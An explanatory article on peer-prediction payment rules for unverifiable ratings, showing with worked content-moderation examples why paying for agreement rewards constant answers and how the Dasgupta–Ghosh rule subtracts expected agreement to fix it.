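# Why paying raters for agreement rewards constant answers, and how subtracting expected agreement corrects it

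## Paying raters when no one can check the answer

Peer prediction is a family of rules for paying people, or computer programs, for judgements that nobody can check. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, write that such rules are needed when there is no true answer, as with personal preferences, or when the true answer is too distant or too costly to observe. The rules score each rater by comparing that rater's reports with another rater's. The simplest rule pays whenever two raters' labels match, so it pays most when everyone gives every item the same label without looking. To correct this, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed subtracting the agreement that the two raters' reporting habits would produce anyway.

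### Why there is no answer key

Image moderation is the most common example. A platform hires people to judge whether each photo that users post is clean or offensive, and the volume is too large to check their work. Over a recent 180-day period, 367 platforms filed about 3.8 billion moderation decisions in the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, a public register that European law requires them to use. Many of those decisions had nothing to do with photos, and software made 43% of them without human help, but the rest are still far too many to review. Platforms also reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users presumably appeal the doubtful decisions first, so the error rate across all decisions is probably lower.

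A requester (the person or company that commissions the ratings) who checked every label would in effect be redoing all the tasks. The requester could instead check a random sample. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismiss this as very wasteful at the scale that would give raters the right incentives, though they leave out the formal argument. Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 payment rules in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and views checking more favorably, arguing that even a small chance of a proper check makes honesty the best policy and that a requester who can check should not rely on peers at all. The two positions are compatible, because a requester who checks one photo in a hundred has to make the pay that depends on each checked photo about a hundred times larger to make the same effort worthwhile.

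Sometimes a check can't settle the answer, because careful people disagree. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) argues that in many moderation tasks, a majority vote produces a single "true" label that hides real disagreement. Opinions can differ widely. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which counts expert verdicts on pairs of prompts and generated images, 1,768 pairs drew one verdict of "unsafe", 2,308 drew six, and 1,143 drew two to five.

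Peer grading has the same difficulty for a different reason. An online course may enrol hundreds of thousands of students, too many for its staff to mark, so the students mark each other's work. Each new student adds assignments to mark as well as a marker, and each can mark only a few, so the number of grades per assignment stays small however large the course becomes. Testing the markers first is of limited help because, as David Evans of the online course provider Udacity pointed out to Dasgupta and Ghosh, students may do their best on a screening exercise and then slacken when the real marking starts.

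Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give four reasons why there may be nothing to check a rater's report against. A product's quality may have no objective measure. The measure may exist but be private, like the number of times an appliance broke down in someone's home. The outcome may be public but depend on the report itself, as when an admissions committee member's vote against a candidate ensures the rejection. Or the outcome may come too late to motivate raters now. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, add the newer case of human preferences that AI companies collect to train language models.

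In each of these cases, the requester has several people's reports on the same item. If those people looked at the item, their reports have a common cause, and that cause is the only thing a payment rule can be based on.

### Raters, signals and strategies

A *rater* is a person or program that judges items and is paid according to its reports. Each item, such as a photo, an essay or a restaurant, is a *task*. A rater who puts *effort* into a task obtains a *signal*, a private impression such as "this photo looks offensive". The rater then submits a *report*, the label that the requester sees, which need not match the signal. To score a rater on a task, the requester compares the rater's report with that of a *reference rater*, another rater who judged the same task.

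Careful rating takes effort and, above all, time. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that content moderators in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds, and often favour the quickest ones. Miller and colleagues report that staff at the news site Slashdot noticed moderators entering ratings faster than anyone could have read the comments, which the staff called "vote dumping". A rater on a flat fee per item is paid the same with or without looking, so if looking takes any effort, a rater who cares only about money will not look.

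In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model of this choice, a rater who makes no effort on a task perceives its true label with probability one half, no better than a guess. A rater who makes the effort perceives it with a higher probability, which can vary between raters and which the requester need not know.

A *strategy* is a rater's plan for whether to look and what to report after each possible signal. With two labels, the main strategies are these.

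| Strategy | Chance of reporting "clean" after seeing "clean" | Chance of reporting "clean" after seeing "offensive" | Worth the effort of looking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Relabelling (swap the two labels) | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Constant "clean" | 1 | 1 | No |
| Constant "offensive" | 0 | 0 | No |
| Coin toss that lands "clean" with probability *r* | *r* | *r* | No |

Constant reports and coin tosses are *uninformed strategies*, meaning that the chance of each report does not depend on what the rater saw or would have seen. Relabelling, which Jurca and Faltings (2014) call the lying strategy in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, is still informative, since anyone who knew about the swap could undo it. If both raters swap, their reports match on exactly the photos where honest reports would have matched, so a rule that counts only matches pays the same in both cases.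 Raters can also mix strategies, for instance by reporting "clean" whenever they see it and tossing a coin otherwise.

All of this assumes that raters care about what they report only because it affects their pay. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe what this assumption excludes, such as a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers. The pay can be points or course marks instead of money, as long as each extra point is worth as much to the rater as the last.

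### Two raters and a pile of photos

In this example, two raters, A and B, label photos "clean" or "offensive". The *base rate* of clean photos is 90%. A rater who looks at a photo sees its true label 80% of the time, whether the photo is clean or offensive. The raters' mistakes are independent, so if A misreads a photo, B is no more likely to misread it. Different photos are unrelated to each other.

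These figures determine how often each pair of signals occurs. On a clean photo, both raters see "clean" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. On an offensive photo, both wrongly see "clean" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Weighting by the base rate, the overall probability that both see "clean" is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.58. Similarly, the probability that both see "offensive" is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.10. Each of the two possible mismatches has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on either kind of photo.

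| | B sees "clean" | B sees "offensive" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A sees "clean"** | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| **A sees "offensive"** | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| **Total** | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The four inner cells are *joint probabilities*, the chances that A sees one thing and B sees another on the same photo. The totals are *marginal probabilities*, the chances for each rater alone. Each rater sees "clean" on 74% of photos. That is less than the base rate of clean photos because there are nine times as many clean photos as offensive ones, so raters misread more of them.

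The marginals do not determine the joint probabilities. If A and B looked at separate piles of photos and each saw "offensive" on 26% of them, both would see "offensive" with probability 0.26 × 0.26, or just under 0.07. The table has 0.10 only because they look at the same photo. B sees "offensive" on 26% of all photos but on 38% of those where A did (0.10 divided by 0.26). Every rule in the peer-prediction literature depends on some link of this kind between one rater's signal and another's.

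Honesty in this setting means reporting the signal rather than one's best guess about the photo. Out of 100 photos, a rater sees "offensive" on 26, of which 8 are offensive and 18 are clean photos the rater misread. A rater who weighed each signal against the base rate and reported the likelier label would therefore call every photo clean and be right 90% of the time, against 80% for a rater who reports what they see. The requester should still prefer the signals because they are more informative when combined. If both raters see "offensive", the chance that the photo is offensive rises to 64%, but the requester couldn't learn this if both raters reported their best guess of "clean".

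For comparison, if the base rate were 60% and everything else stayed the same, both raters would see "clean" with probability 0.40 and both would see "offensive" with probability 0.28. Each kind of mismatch would still have probability 0.16, because it depends only on the raters' accuracy. Each rater would see "clean" 56% of the time.

Real streams of content are often more lopsided than 90 to 10. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, collected all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, had three people label each tweet in a large sample, and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. Platforms use software to pick out suspicious items before reviewers see them. But about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% by the software's score, which implies that a reviewer would still find roughly 95 in 100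 of those top-scoring tweets harmless. Hateful items can also be the large majority. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *AnimalFarm*, asked image generators for hateful pictures and had at least two annotators label each result; 95.9% of the 13,124 images were hateful.

### Equilibrium, and the best-paid equilibrium

A rater's pay depends on what someone else reports, so the raters are playing a game. The standard tool for predicting how players will act is the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose two friends must meet at one of two cafés and cannot phone each other. Both going to the good café is an equilibrium, because a friend who went to the other one would sit alone. Both going to the bad café is also an equilibrium for the same reason, even though both friends would be happier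 at the good one.

Honest rating is an equilibrium if a rater who expects the reference rater to look at the item and report honestly does best by doing the same, even after accounting for the effort. This guarantee is weaker than the one an answer key would provide, because honesty is best only as long as the other raters are honest. When the requester can compare reports with the truth, Lehmann notes, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever other raters do.

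A payment rule may make honest reporting an equilibrium, so that each rater does best by reporting honestly when the others do, and yet pay everyone more if they all report "clean" on every photo. Raters could settle on "clean" without conspiring, since it is an obvious choice when it fits nine photos in ten. Shnayder and colleagues worry that such a rule could do harm by teaching people who would otherwise have been truthful to misreport for the money. Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore require that looking at every photo and reporting honestly be an equilibrium, and that it be the *best-paid equilibrium*, the one that gives every rater the most.

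Honest rating must earn strictly more than blind agreement, because only honest rating requires the effort of looking at the item. Any advantage in pay is enough, however small, since the requester can multiply all payments by the same constant until the gap more than makes up for that effort. Most of the analysis can therefore leave effort aside and compare only how much each strategy earns.

### Where the question came from

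The name "peer prediction" comes from Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser, whose 2002 working paper suggested paying each buyer who reviews a product according to how well the review predicts a later buyer's. *Management Science* published the developed theory in 2005 as *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Their requester knows the joint probabilities in advance, uses them to turn one rater's report into a forecast of the reference rater's report, and pays for the accuracy of the forecast. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, but Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings showed in 2005 that with two labels and a single reference rater, every such rule has another equilibrium that pays more. Miller and colleagues had also considered effort, and showed that larger payments could make looking worthwhile for a rater whose peers look and report honestly. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh treated each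 rater's accuracy as depending on whether the rater chose to look, and compared honest effort with every other equilibrium. They also gave each rater several tasks. Two raters who looked at a single photo can produce the same reports as two who always say "clean", but with many photos the requester can see how often each rater says "clean" and work out how much of their agreement those rates alone would explain.

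## Why always reporting the same label beats honest rating

*Plain agreement pay* gives a rater 1 when their report matches the reference rater's report on the same task, and 0 otherwise. The argument against it needs only three premises: pay depends only on whether the two reports match, any rater can choose a label before seeing the task, and looking at the task takes effort.

Suppose both raters say "clean" to every photo without looking. Each earns 1 every time, which is the most the rule ever pays. A rater who switched to "offensive" on some photos would lose the pay for them, and a rater who began looking at the photos would earn no more. Always saying "clean" is therefore an equilibrium, and so is always saying "offensive", with the same pay. Honest raters could earn as much only if they never disagreed, and they would still have to spend effort looking at the photos.

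### The photo example under plain agreement pay

In the example of raters A and B, where 90% of the photos are clean, two honest raters both say "clean" on 58 photos in 100 and both say "offensive" on 10. They earn an average of 0.68 per photo, while two raters who always say "clean" earn 1.00.

At this base rate, honesty is not even an equilibrium. A rater who sees "offensive" expects an honest reference rater to say "offensive" only 38% of the time, so saying "clean" is more likely to match. On the 26 photos in 100 where the rater sees "offensive", honest reports produce 10 matches, while saying "clean" would produce 16. A rater who always says "clean" without looking at the photos therefore earns 0.74 instead of 0.68 when the reference rater is honest.

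With a base rate of 60%, honesty becomes an equilibrium. A rater who sees "offensive" expects an honest reference rater to agree 64% of the time, and one who sees "clean" expects 71%. But two honest raters still match on only 68% of photos.

| Strategies | Pay per photo, 90% clean | Pay per photo, 60% clean |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters honest | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Always "clean", with an honest reference rater | 0.74 | 0.56 |
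| Both always "clean" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Honesty is an equilibrium under plain agreement pay only if raters' beliefs meet a condition that *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls self-dominance. After any signal, a rater must think that others are more likely to report that signal than any alternative. In the photo example, this means the share of photos with the more common label must be smaller than the raters' accuracy. If their peers are honest, raters who are right 80% of the time will report honestly when 79% of the photos are clean, but not when 81% are. About 95% of the tweets in the stream of suspicious tweets that Tonneau and colleagues studied were harmless, so raters there would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

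### Higher pay and anonymous raters

At the 60% base rate, paying more for each match protects an honest group against one lazy member, but it doesn't make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. If the pay is multiplied by ten, a rater whose reference rater is honest earns 6.80 by looking and 5.60 by always saying "clean", so looking is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 1.20, up from 0.12. But when all raters always say "clean", each earns 3.20 more than an honest rater in an honest group, up from 0.32. At the 90% base rate, higher pay only increases the reward for abandoning honesty.

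Keeping raters anonymous so that they can't make a deal helps only if they have no obvious label to settle on. If "clean" and "offensive" were equally natural choices, two strangers who each picked one without looking at the photo would match half the time and earn 0.50, which is less than honest raters earn. But when most photos are clean, "clean" is the obvious choice, and strangers can settle on it without communicating. At the 60% base rate, a rater does better by always saying "clean" once more than about 21% of the other raters do so, even if looking at the photos takes no effort.

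If raters can't tell which label the others will choose, a public hint is enough to coordinate them. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings imagine a blog post analysing the payment rule and announcing the most profitable report. Raters who read it could follow the advice without contacting each other.

A requester may find it hard to tell from the reports whether raters have settled on one label. Jurca and Faltings (2005), in *Eliminating Undesired Equilibrium Points from Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms*, mention that 99.1% of feedback on eBay was positive. Nearly all the trades may have gone well, or users may have settled on positive reports whatever happened. eBay did not pay for agreement, but buyers who complained about a seller often received a complaint in return, which also made positive reports the safe choice.

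### Different pay for different labels

A requester who knows that offensive photos are rare could pay more for matching on them. Suppose 90% of photos are clean, a match on "clean" pays $1, and a match on "offensive" pays $2. A rater who sees "offensive" expects $0.77 from reporting it and $0.62 from saying "clean". A rater who sees "clean" expects $0.78 from honesty and $0.43 from lying. Honesty is an equilibrium again, and earns $0.78 per photo on average. But two raters who always say "clean" each earn $1 per photo, and two who always say "offensive" each earn $2.

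Jurca and Faltings, in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, find the same pattern in a scheme for rating plumbers. It pays a customer $1.54 for a good review that matches another customer's and $2.62 for a matching bad review. If the other customer is honest, an honest review earns $1 more on average than a lie, whether the job went well or badly. But honest customers earn only about $1.40 on average, so they would all earn more by always giving good reviews, for $1.54 each, or always giving bad ones, for $2.62 each.

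No choice of payments avoids this when there are two labels and one reference report. Let *M* be the extra pay for matching instead of mismatching when the reference rater says "clean", and let *N* be the extra pay for matching when the reference rater says "offensive". Let *p* be the chance that the reference rater saw "clean" given that the rater did, and *q* the same chance given that the rater saw "offensive". Because the two are looking at the same photo, *p* is larger than *q*. If the reference rater is honest, honesty is strictly best when

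- after seeing "clean", *pM* > (1 − *p*)*N*;
- after seeing "offensive", (1 − *q*)*N* > *qM*.

Multiplying the first line by (1 − *q*) and the second by (1 − *p*), then adding them, gives (*p* − *q*)*M* > 0, so *M* is positive. Multiplying by *q* and *p* instead shows that *N* is positive too. So any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium must pay more for matching than for mismatching, whatever the reference rater says, and this makes both constant reports equilibria. The rule's largest payment is therefore for a match, on either "clean" or "offensive". Raters who all give that label every time always collect this payment, while honest raters get less whenever they disagree.

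The proof also covers the forecast-based payments of Miller and colleagues, although these look quite different from agreement pay. Miller and colleagues grade each forecast with a *scoring rule*, and a *proper* scoring rule gives the best expected grade to a forecaster who states the true probabilities. In the 2005 paper, Jurca and Faltings give the example of a service that satisfies 90% of its customers if it is good and 15% if it is bad, with a 40% chance that it is good. A report of "satisfied" becomes a forecast that the next customer will be satisfied with probability 75%. That forecast earns 0.95 if the next customer reports satisfaction and 0.32 otherwise, so an honest satisfied customer expects 0.79 if the others are honest too. If all customers say "satisfied" regardless of their experience, each of them earns 0.95.

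A scoring rule can also have many more equilibria than these. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) proves that with two positively related signals, every strictly proper scoring rule has between seven and nine. In the paper's restaurant example, customers can all be honest, all report "satisfied", all report "unsatisfied", or all toss a coin that lands "satisfied" about 59% of the time. The other three equilibria are mixtures, such as reporting "satisfied" after every good meal and sometimes after a bad one. Honesty pays about 0.53 after a good meal, only 0.006 more than lying would. Everyone earns 0.715 if all always report "satisfied" but only 0.358 if all always report "unsatisfied", so a constant report doesn't always pay more than honesty.

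### Why some blind equilibrium always exists

A weaker result holds with more labels or more reference raters, where the two-label proof no longer applies. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) shows that every payment rule with a finite set of possible reports has an equilibrium in which no report depends on what any rater saw.

The proof starts with a game without photos, in which the raters choose labels and are paid under the same rule for the combination they choose. This game has finitely many moves, and the mathematician John Nash proved that every such game has an equilibrium, possibly one in which players choose at random. That equilibrium is still an equilibrium when the raters get their photos back. If everyone else ignores the photos, a rater who looks at them learns nothing about what the others will report, so looking can't raise the rater's pay.

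The result holds however many tasks each rater has, so it also applies to the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh. But it shows only that a blind equilibrium exists, not how much it pays, and a requester can accept one that pays less than honest rating.

Waggoner and Chen also prove that no payment rule can make honesty strictly best for every possible group of raters unless it takes account of what those raters are likely to know. Suppose one rater can recognise a banned symbol and the others can't. The others' reports are the same whether or not the symbol is there, so comparing reports gives the expert no reason to mention it. If the requester paid everyone a flat fee instead, the expert would earn the same whether or not they were honest.

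### The ESP game and what agreement elicits

Rewarding agreement has nevertheless worked well in practice. In the ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described in 2004, two players see the same image and separately type words that describe it. When both type the same word, they score points and move on to the next image. The game collected labels for more than a hundred million images.

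Part of the explanation is that the game makes it hard for players to agree without looking at the image. It pairs them at random, so they have only the image to coordinate on. They can also type any word they know instead of choosing between two buttons, and Shnayder and colleagues note that a large choice of answers makes it harder to converge on one without looking. Equilibria in which players ignore the image still exist, since two players who both typed "the" for every image would score every time.

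Waggoner and Chen also study what such games elicit when they work. They consider *output agreement*, a class of rules that pay two people more the closer their answers are. Plain agreement pay is the simplest case. Their main result is that if a question has a single correct answer for any given state of knowledge, some output-agreement rule has a strict equilibrium in which both people give the answer that their *common knowledge* supports. Common knowledge is what both know, both know that the other knows, and so on without end. If a dog breeder and a passer-by see a photo of a vizsla, both know it shows a dog and can assume the other knows it too. The breeder is paid for typing "dog" and probably gets nothing for "vizsla".

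That suits a game meant to collect everyday words, but it suits moderation much less. In the photo example, each rater misreads some photos and neither knows which, so every pair of signals is possible and nothing about a particular photo is common knowledge. The raters share only the base rate, which favors "clean", so the equilibrium that explains the ESP game's success leads them to report "clean" every time.

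A rater who knows the right answer may also learn not to report it. Waggoner and Chen give an abstract example, applied here to photos. Suppose 40% of photos are offensive, 35% are clean but look doubtful, and 25% are obviously clean. The first rater can always tell offensive photos from clean ones, but can't tell the two kinds of clean photo apart. The second rater can recognise only the obviously clean photos. Any other photo is slightly more likely to be offensive than clean (40 against 35), so the second rater calls it offensive. When the first rater sees a clean photo, it is more likely to be doubtful than obvious (35 against 25), so the second rater will probably call it offensive. The first rater says "offensive" too in order to match, and now gives that label to every photo. The second rater's best response is to do the same. Both raters started out honest, but they end up calling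 every photo offensive, even though 60% are clean and the first rater can always tell which.

### Repairs that use a single task

A requester who has more than two reports on the same photo no longer has to pay the most for agreement. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings observe that even a good plumber sometimes does a bad job, so perfect agreement among customers is a little suspicious. They pay a report most when all but one of the reference reports agree with it. The payments below are for four customers and the same plumbers as before, and "a trifle" means any small positive amount.

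| Number of the other three who report good work | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for reporting bad work | 0 | $12.37 | 0 | a trifle |
| Pay for reporting good work | a trifle | 0 | $6.29 | 0 |

If everyone says "good", each customer earns nothing and could earn a small amount by saying "bad", so the constant report is no longer an equilibrium. The rule needs at least four customers because it must pay more for "bad" at one count of good reports from the others and more for "good" at a higher count, and neither count can be unanimous. With three customers, there are only two others, and the only count that isn't unanimous is one.

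The repair works only if the requester knows how often good and bad plumbers do good work, and how common each kind is. The customers also must not talk after the job is done. If they did, each customer would know what the others were going to report, and no payment rule can make "good" pay more after good work and "bad" pay more after bad work when the others' reports are the same. Jurca and Faltings prove that no rule makes honesty the only equilibrium if customers can agree beforehand that some will always say "good" and the rest will always say "bad". Honesty can still be an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everybody.

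They also leave out strategies that involve chance, because they think people are unlikely to use anything so complicated. Dasgupta and Ghosh object to this restriction, and it matters for the payments in the table. If all four customers ignore the plumber's work and toss a coin that lands "good" 66% of the time, each does equally well with either report, so the coin toss is an equilibrium. It pays each customer about $2.80, compared with about $1.82 for honesty. Under a cheaper scheme from the same paper, honesty pays about $1.30 and the corresponding coin toss about $0.97. That scheme pays for unanimity, but slightly less than honest customers earn on average.

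Kong and colleagues first choose a scoring rule under which honest reporting pays more than every other equilibrium except the two in which all raters always report the same label. They then fine each rater whenever all the other raters give the same report. Raters can't affect their own fines, so the equilibria stay the same, but the constant ones now pay badly.

Honest raters sometimes agree unanimously too, and they are then fined as well. If raters are 80% accurate, a rater's four peers will all call a clean photo "clean" 41% of the time, ten peers 11% of the time, and 29 peers about once in 650 photos. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 raters are enough for a product that satisfies between half and nine tenths of its buyers. They note that with only two raters, nothing can make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. Their method also requires the requester to know the probabilities in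 advance, and one signal has to be more common than the other, since otherwise raters who all swapped the labels would earn as much as honest ones. Thirty reports may be reasonable for a restaurant, but collecting that many for a photo that a moderator spends 19 seconds on would multiply the cost of the work many times over.

### Rankings, where plain agreement can work

Comparing reports on a single set of items may be enough when the task is ranking. Chen and colleagues ask raters to rank several items, such as essays or a language model's answers. A rater gains a point for each pair of items that a peer ranks in the same order and loses a point for each pair that the peer ranks in the opposite order.

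Honesty is an equilibrium here under much milder conditions than in the photo example. The assumptions are that no item is more likely than another to be good before anyone looks, and that raters are more likely to perceive two items in their true order than in reverse. A rater who finds essay 3 better than essay 5 should therefore expect a peer to agree, however noisy they both are. No base rate favors the opposite answer, because every pair has one better item and one worse.

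Raters can still give a constant report by ranking the essays in the order they appear on the screen. If they all do this and see the same order, they agree on every pair and earn the maximum. If the requester shuffles the essays separately for each rater, two raters who both rank by position agree on half the pairs and earn zero on average. Chen and colleagues prove that if strategies can't depend on how the items are numbered, honest ranking pays more than any other strategy except a shared reversal, in which everyone ranks from worst to best.

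Raters must also be unable to recognise the items by other means. Raters who agreed to put longer answers first would still match after a shuffle, which may be why Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a language model's answers as well as shuffling them. Labels can't be shuffled in the same way, because a rater has to know which button means "clean" to report honestly, and a rater who knows that can press it on every photo.

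## The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule: agreement minus expected agreement

A requester who gives each rater several photos can compare A's report on one photo with B's report on a different one. Raters who look at the photos agree more often when they report on the same photo, because their signals share a cause only in that case. Raters who don't look agree equally often whether the photos are the same or different. For example, two raters who always say "clean" match on every pair of reports.

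In the example where 90% of photos are clean, honest raters match on 68% of the photos they share. On different photos, both say "clean" with probability 0.74 × 0.74 and both say "offensive" with probability 0.26 × 0.26, so they match about 61.5% of the time. This is their *expected agreement*, the rate at which they would match if each reported at random with their own report frequencies. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule estimates it from their reports and subtracts the estimate, called the *baseline*, from the score for matching, which leaves honest raters about 0.065 per photo. Blind equilibria still exist, as they must under any rule, but raters in them earn nothing on average. Faltings, in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, credits Dasgupta and Ghosh with being the first to achieve this by subtraction.

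### The rule step by step

To pay rater A for a report on one photo, the requester does the following:

1. Choose a reference rater, B, who labelled the same photo.
2. Set the match score to 1 if A and B gave the photo the same label, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Take *d* other photos that A labelled and *d* other photos that B labelled, with no photo in both sets.
4. Let *f* be the share of A's *d* photos that A called "clean", and let *g* be the share of B's *d* photos that B called "clean".
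5. Compute the baseline, *fg* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*).
6. Pay A the match score minus the baseline, multiplied by a fixed amount large enough to cover the effort of looking.

The requester repeats these steps for each of A's photos and adds up the results. Shnayder and colleagues call the shared photo the *bonus task* and the other photos the *penalty tasks*. The calculation uses only the raters' reports, so the requester doesn't need to know the base rate or how accurate anyone is.

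Suppose A labels photos 1 to 5, B labels photos 5 to 9, and *d* is 4.

| Photo | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (shared) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's report | clean | clean | offensive | clean | clean | | | | |
| B's report | | | | | clean | clean | offensive | clean | clean |

Each rater said "clean" on three of four other photos, so *f* and *g* are both 0.75. The baseline is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. The raters agree on photo 5, so A earns 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. If B had called photo 5 "offensive", A would have lost 0.625.

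We can also find the baseline by counting. Pairing each of A's four other reports with each of B's four gives 16 pairs. Nine pairs match on "clean" and one matches on "offensive", so the baseline is 10/16, or 0.625. It is therefore the raters' actual rate of agreement on different photos.

The deduction has to depend on what the raters report. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) considers replacing one of the two penalty reports with the toss of a fair coin. The coin matches the remaining report half the time whatever the raters do, so the average deduction is the same for everyone and the rule creates the same incentives as paying for agreement alone.

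### What blind raters earn

If A and B both say "clean" on every photo, *f* and *g* are both 1, and so is the baseline. The match score is also 1, so each rater earns 0 on every photo. If A always says "clean" and B always says "offensive", the match score and the baseline are both 0, so each rater again earns 0.

Raters could try to look honest by tossing a coin that lands "clean" 90% of the time, the true share of clean photos. Two such raters match on a shared photo with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The baseline depends on their other tosses. If A gets three "clean" tosses out of four and B gets four, it is 0.75. The two sets of tosses are independent, so the average of *fg* is the average of *f* times the average of *g*, or 0.81. Similarly, the average of (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*) is 0.01. The baseline therefore also averages 0.82, so the raters earn 0 on average.

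A rater who ignores the photos also earns 0 on average, even when the reference rater is honest. If A always says "clean", B agrees on 74% of the shared photos, but B also says "clean" on 74% of the other photos, so subtracting expected agreement leaves 0.

| Strategies, with 90% of photos clean | Average match score | Average baseline | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.680 | 0.615 | 0.065 |
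| Always "clean", with an honest reference rater | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0 |
| Both always "clean" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both toss a coin that lands "clean" 90% of the time | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0 |

When raters were paid only for agreement, the honest raters earned the least of these four. The next section proves that under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, no other combination of strategies earns more than honesty.

### How many other photos to use

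Dasgupta and Ghosh single out two values of *d*. The smallest is 1, which means the baseline uses one other report from each rater. The baseline is 1 if those two reports match and 0 if they don't, so A's pay for a photo is 1, 0 or −1. In the example, honest raters earn 1 on about 26% of photos, lose 1 on about 20%, and earn nothing on the rest. The largest value is *D* − 1, where *D* is the number of photos each rater labels, and it uses all of each rater's other photos.

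Average pay is the same for every *d*, so the choice of *d* doesn't matter to a rater who cares only about average pay. Dasgupta and Ghosh leave open how it affects other raters. Shnayder and colleagues describe the rule with one penalty report from each rater because this is simpler to explain. They suggest that averaging over all pairs of penalty reports may be better in practice, since pay then varies less from photo to photo.

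If the penalty uses all the other photos each rater labeled, A and the reference rater must share exactly one photo, because their two sets of penalty photos can't overlap. Dasgupta and Ghosh give a way to arrange this, which is easiest to picture as a grid. Suppose there are 25 photos in five rows of five, and some raters each label a row while others each label a column. Every row crosses every column at one photo, so a row rater and a column rater can always score each other. Two raters with the same column share all five photos, so they can't score each other, but both can use row raters as their reference raters.

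The method needs at least *D*² photos. For moderators who label 1,500 photos in a shift, that would be 2.25 million. A requester could avoid this by splitting each shift into batches of 50 and treating each batch as a separate job, which would need only 2,500.

When *d* is 1, the condition is much easier to meet. Shnayder and colleagues point out that two raters and three tasks are enough, even if both raters do all three. Photo 1 can be the bonus task, while A's penalty report comes from photo 2 and B's from photo 3.

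### Using each report equally often

In the original rule, every photo is both a bonus task and a penalty task for other photos. Dasgupta and Ghosh require each of a rater's reports to count in exactly *d* baselines. When *d* is 1, the requester can use photo 2 in the baseline for photo 1, photo 3 in the baseline for photo 2, and so on, with photo 1 in the baseline for the last photo.

A's choice of label when B is honest shows the reason for this condition. If A sees "clean", saying "clean" is 57 percentage points more likely to match than saying "offensive". If A sees "offensive", saying "clean" is still 23 points more likely to match, because most photos are clean. But each time a report counts in a baseline, saying "clean" lowers A's payment by 0.74 on average and saying "offensive" lowers it by 0.26, a difference of 48 points.

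| Baselines in which the report counts | Extra cost of saying "clean" | A's best report after seeing "clean" | A's best report after seeing "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "clean" | "clean" |
| 1 | 0.48 | "clean" | "offensive" |
| 2 | 0.96 | "offensive" | "offensive" |

A has a reason to look only when a report counts exactly once in the baselines. If it doesn't count at all, A is paid for plain agreement and does best to say "clean" without looking. If it counts twice, saying "clean" lowers A's pay so much that A does best to say "offensive" without looking.

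Dasgupta and Ghosh also require that a rater expect equally accurate reference raters on every photo. A rater who knew that the reference raters for one photo were careless might not bother to look at that photo. To prevent this, the requester can put the raters in a random order before assigning the photos.

### Why the penalty photos must be different

The baseline should measure how often A and B match for reasons unrelated to any particular photo. If *d* is 1 and both penalty reports are about the same photo, honest raters match on it 68% of the time, as on the bonus task. They then earn nothing on average for the effort of looking at the photos.

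An overlap reduces honest pay less when there are more penalty photos. If both raters' penalty reports come from the same four photos, 4 of the 16 pairs of reports are about the same photo. Honest agreement on those pairs raises the average baseline and cuts honest pay by a quarter, from 0.065 to 0.049. Blind raters still earn 0, so the overlap only weakens the reward for looking.

### Why raters must not know which tasks are which

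Shnayder and colleagues use a version of the rule in which some tasks serve only as bonus tasks and others only as penalty tasks. A rater who could tell them apart could easily cheat. Suppose B is honest and A says "clean" on every bonus task and "offensive" on every penalty task, without looking at any of them. A matches B on 74% of bonus tasks but only 26% of penalty pairs, so A earns 0.48 per bonus task, more than seven times the honest pay. If B helps by always saying "clean", both earn 1 per bonus task, the maximum under the rule.

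The requester can prevent this by choosing the bonus and penalty tasks at random after assigning the photos. The mechanism in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) randomly draws a bonus task, then a different penalty task for each rater from the remaining tasks.

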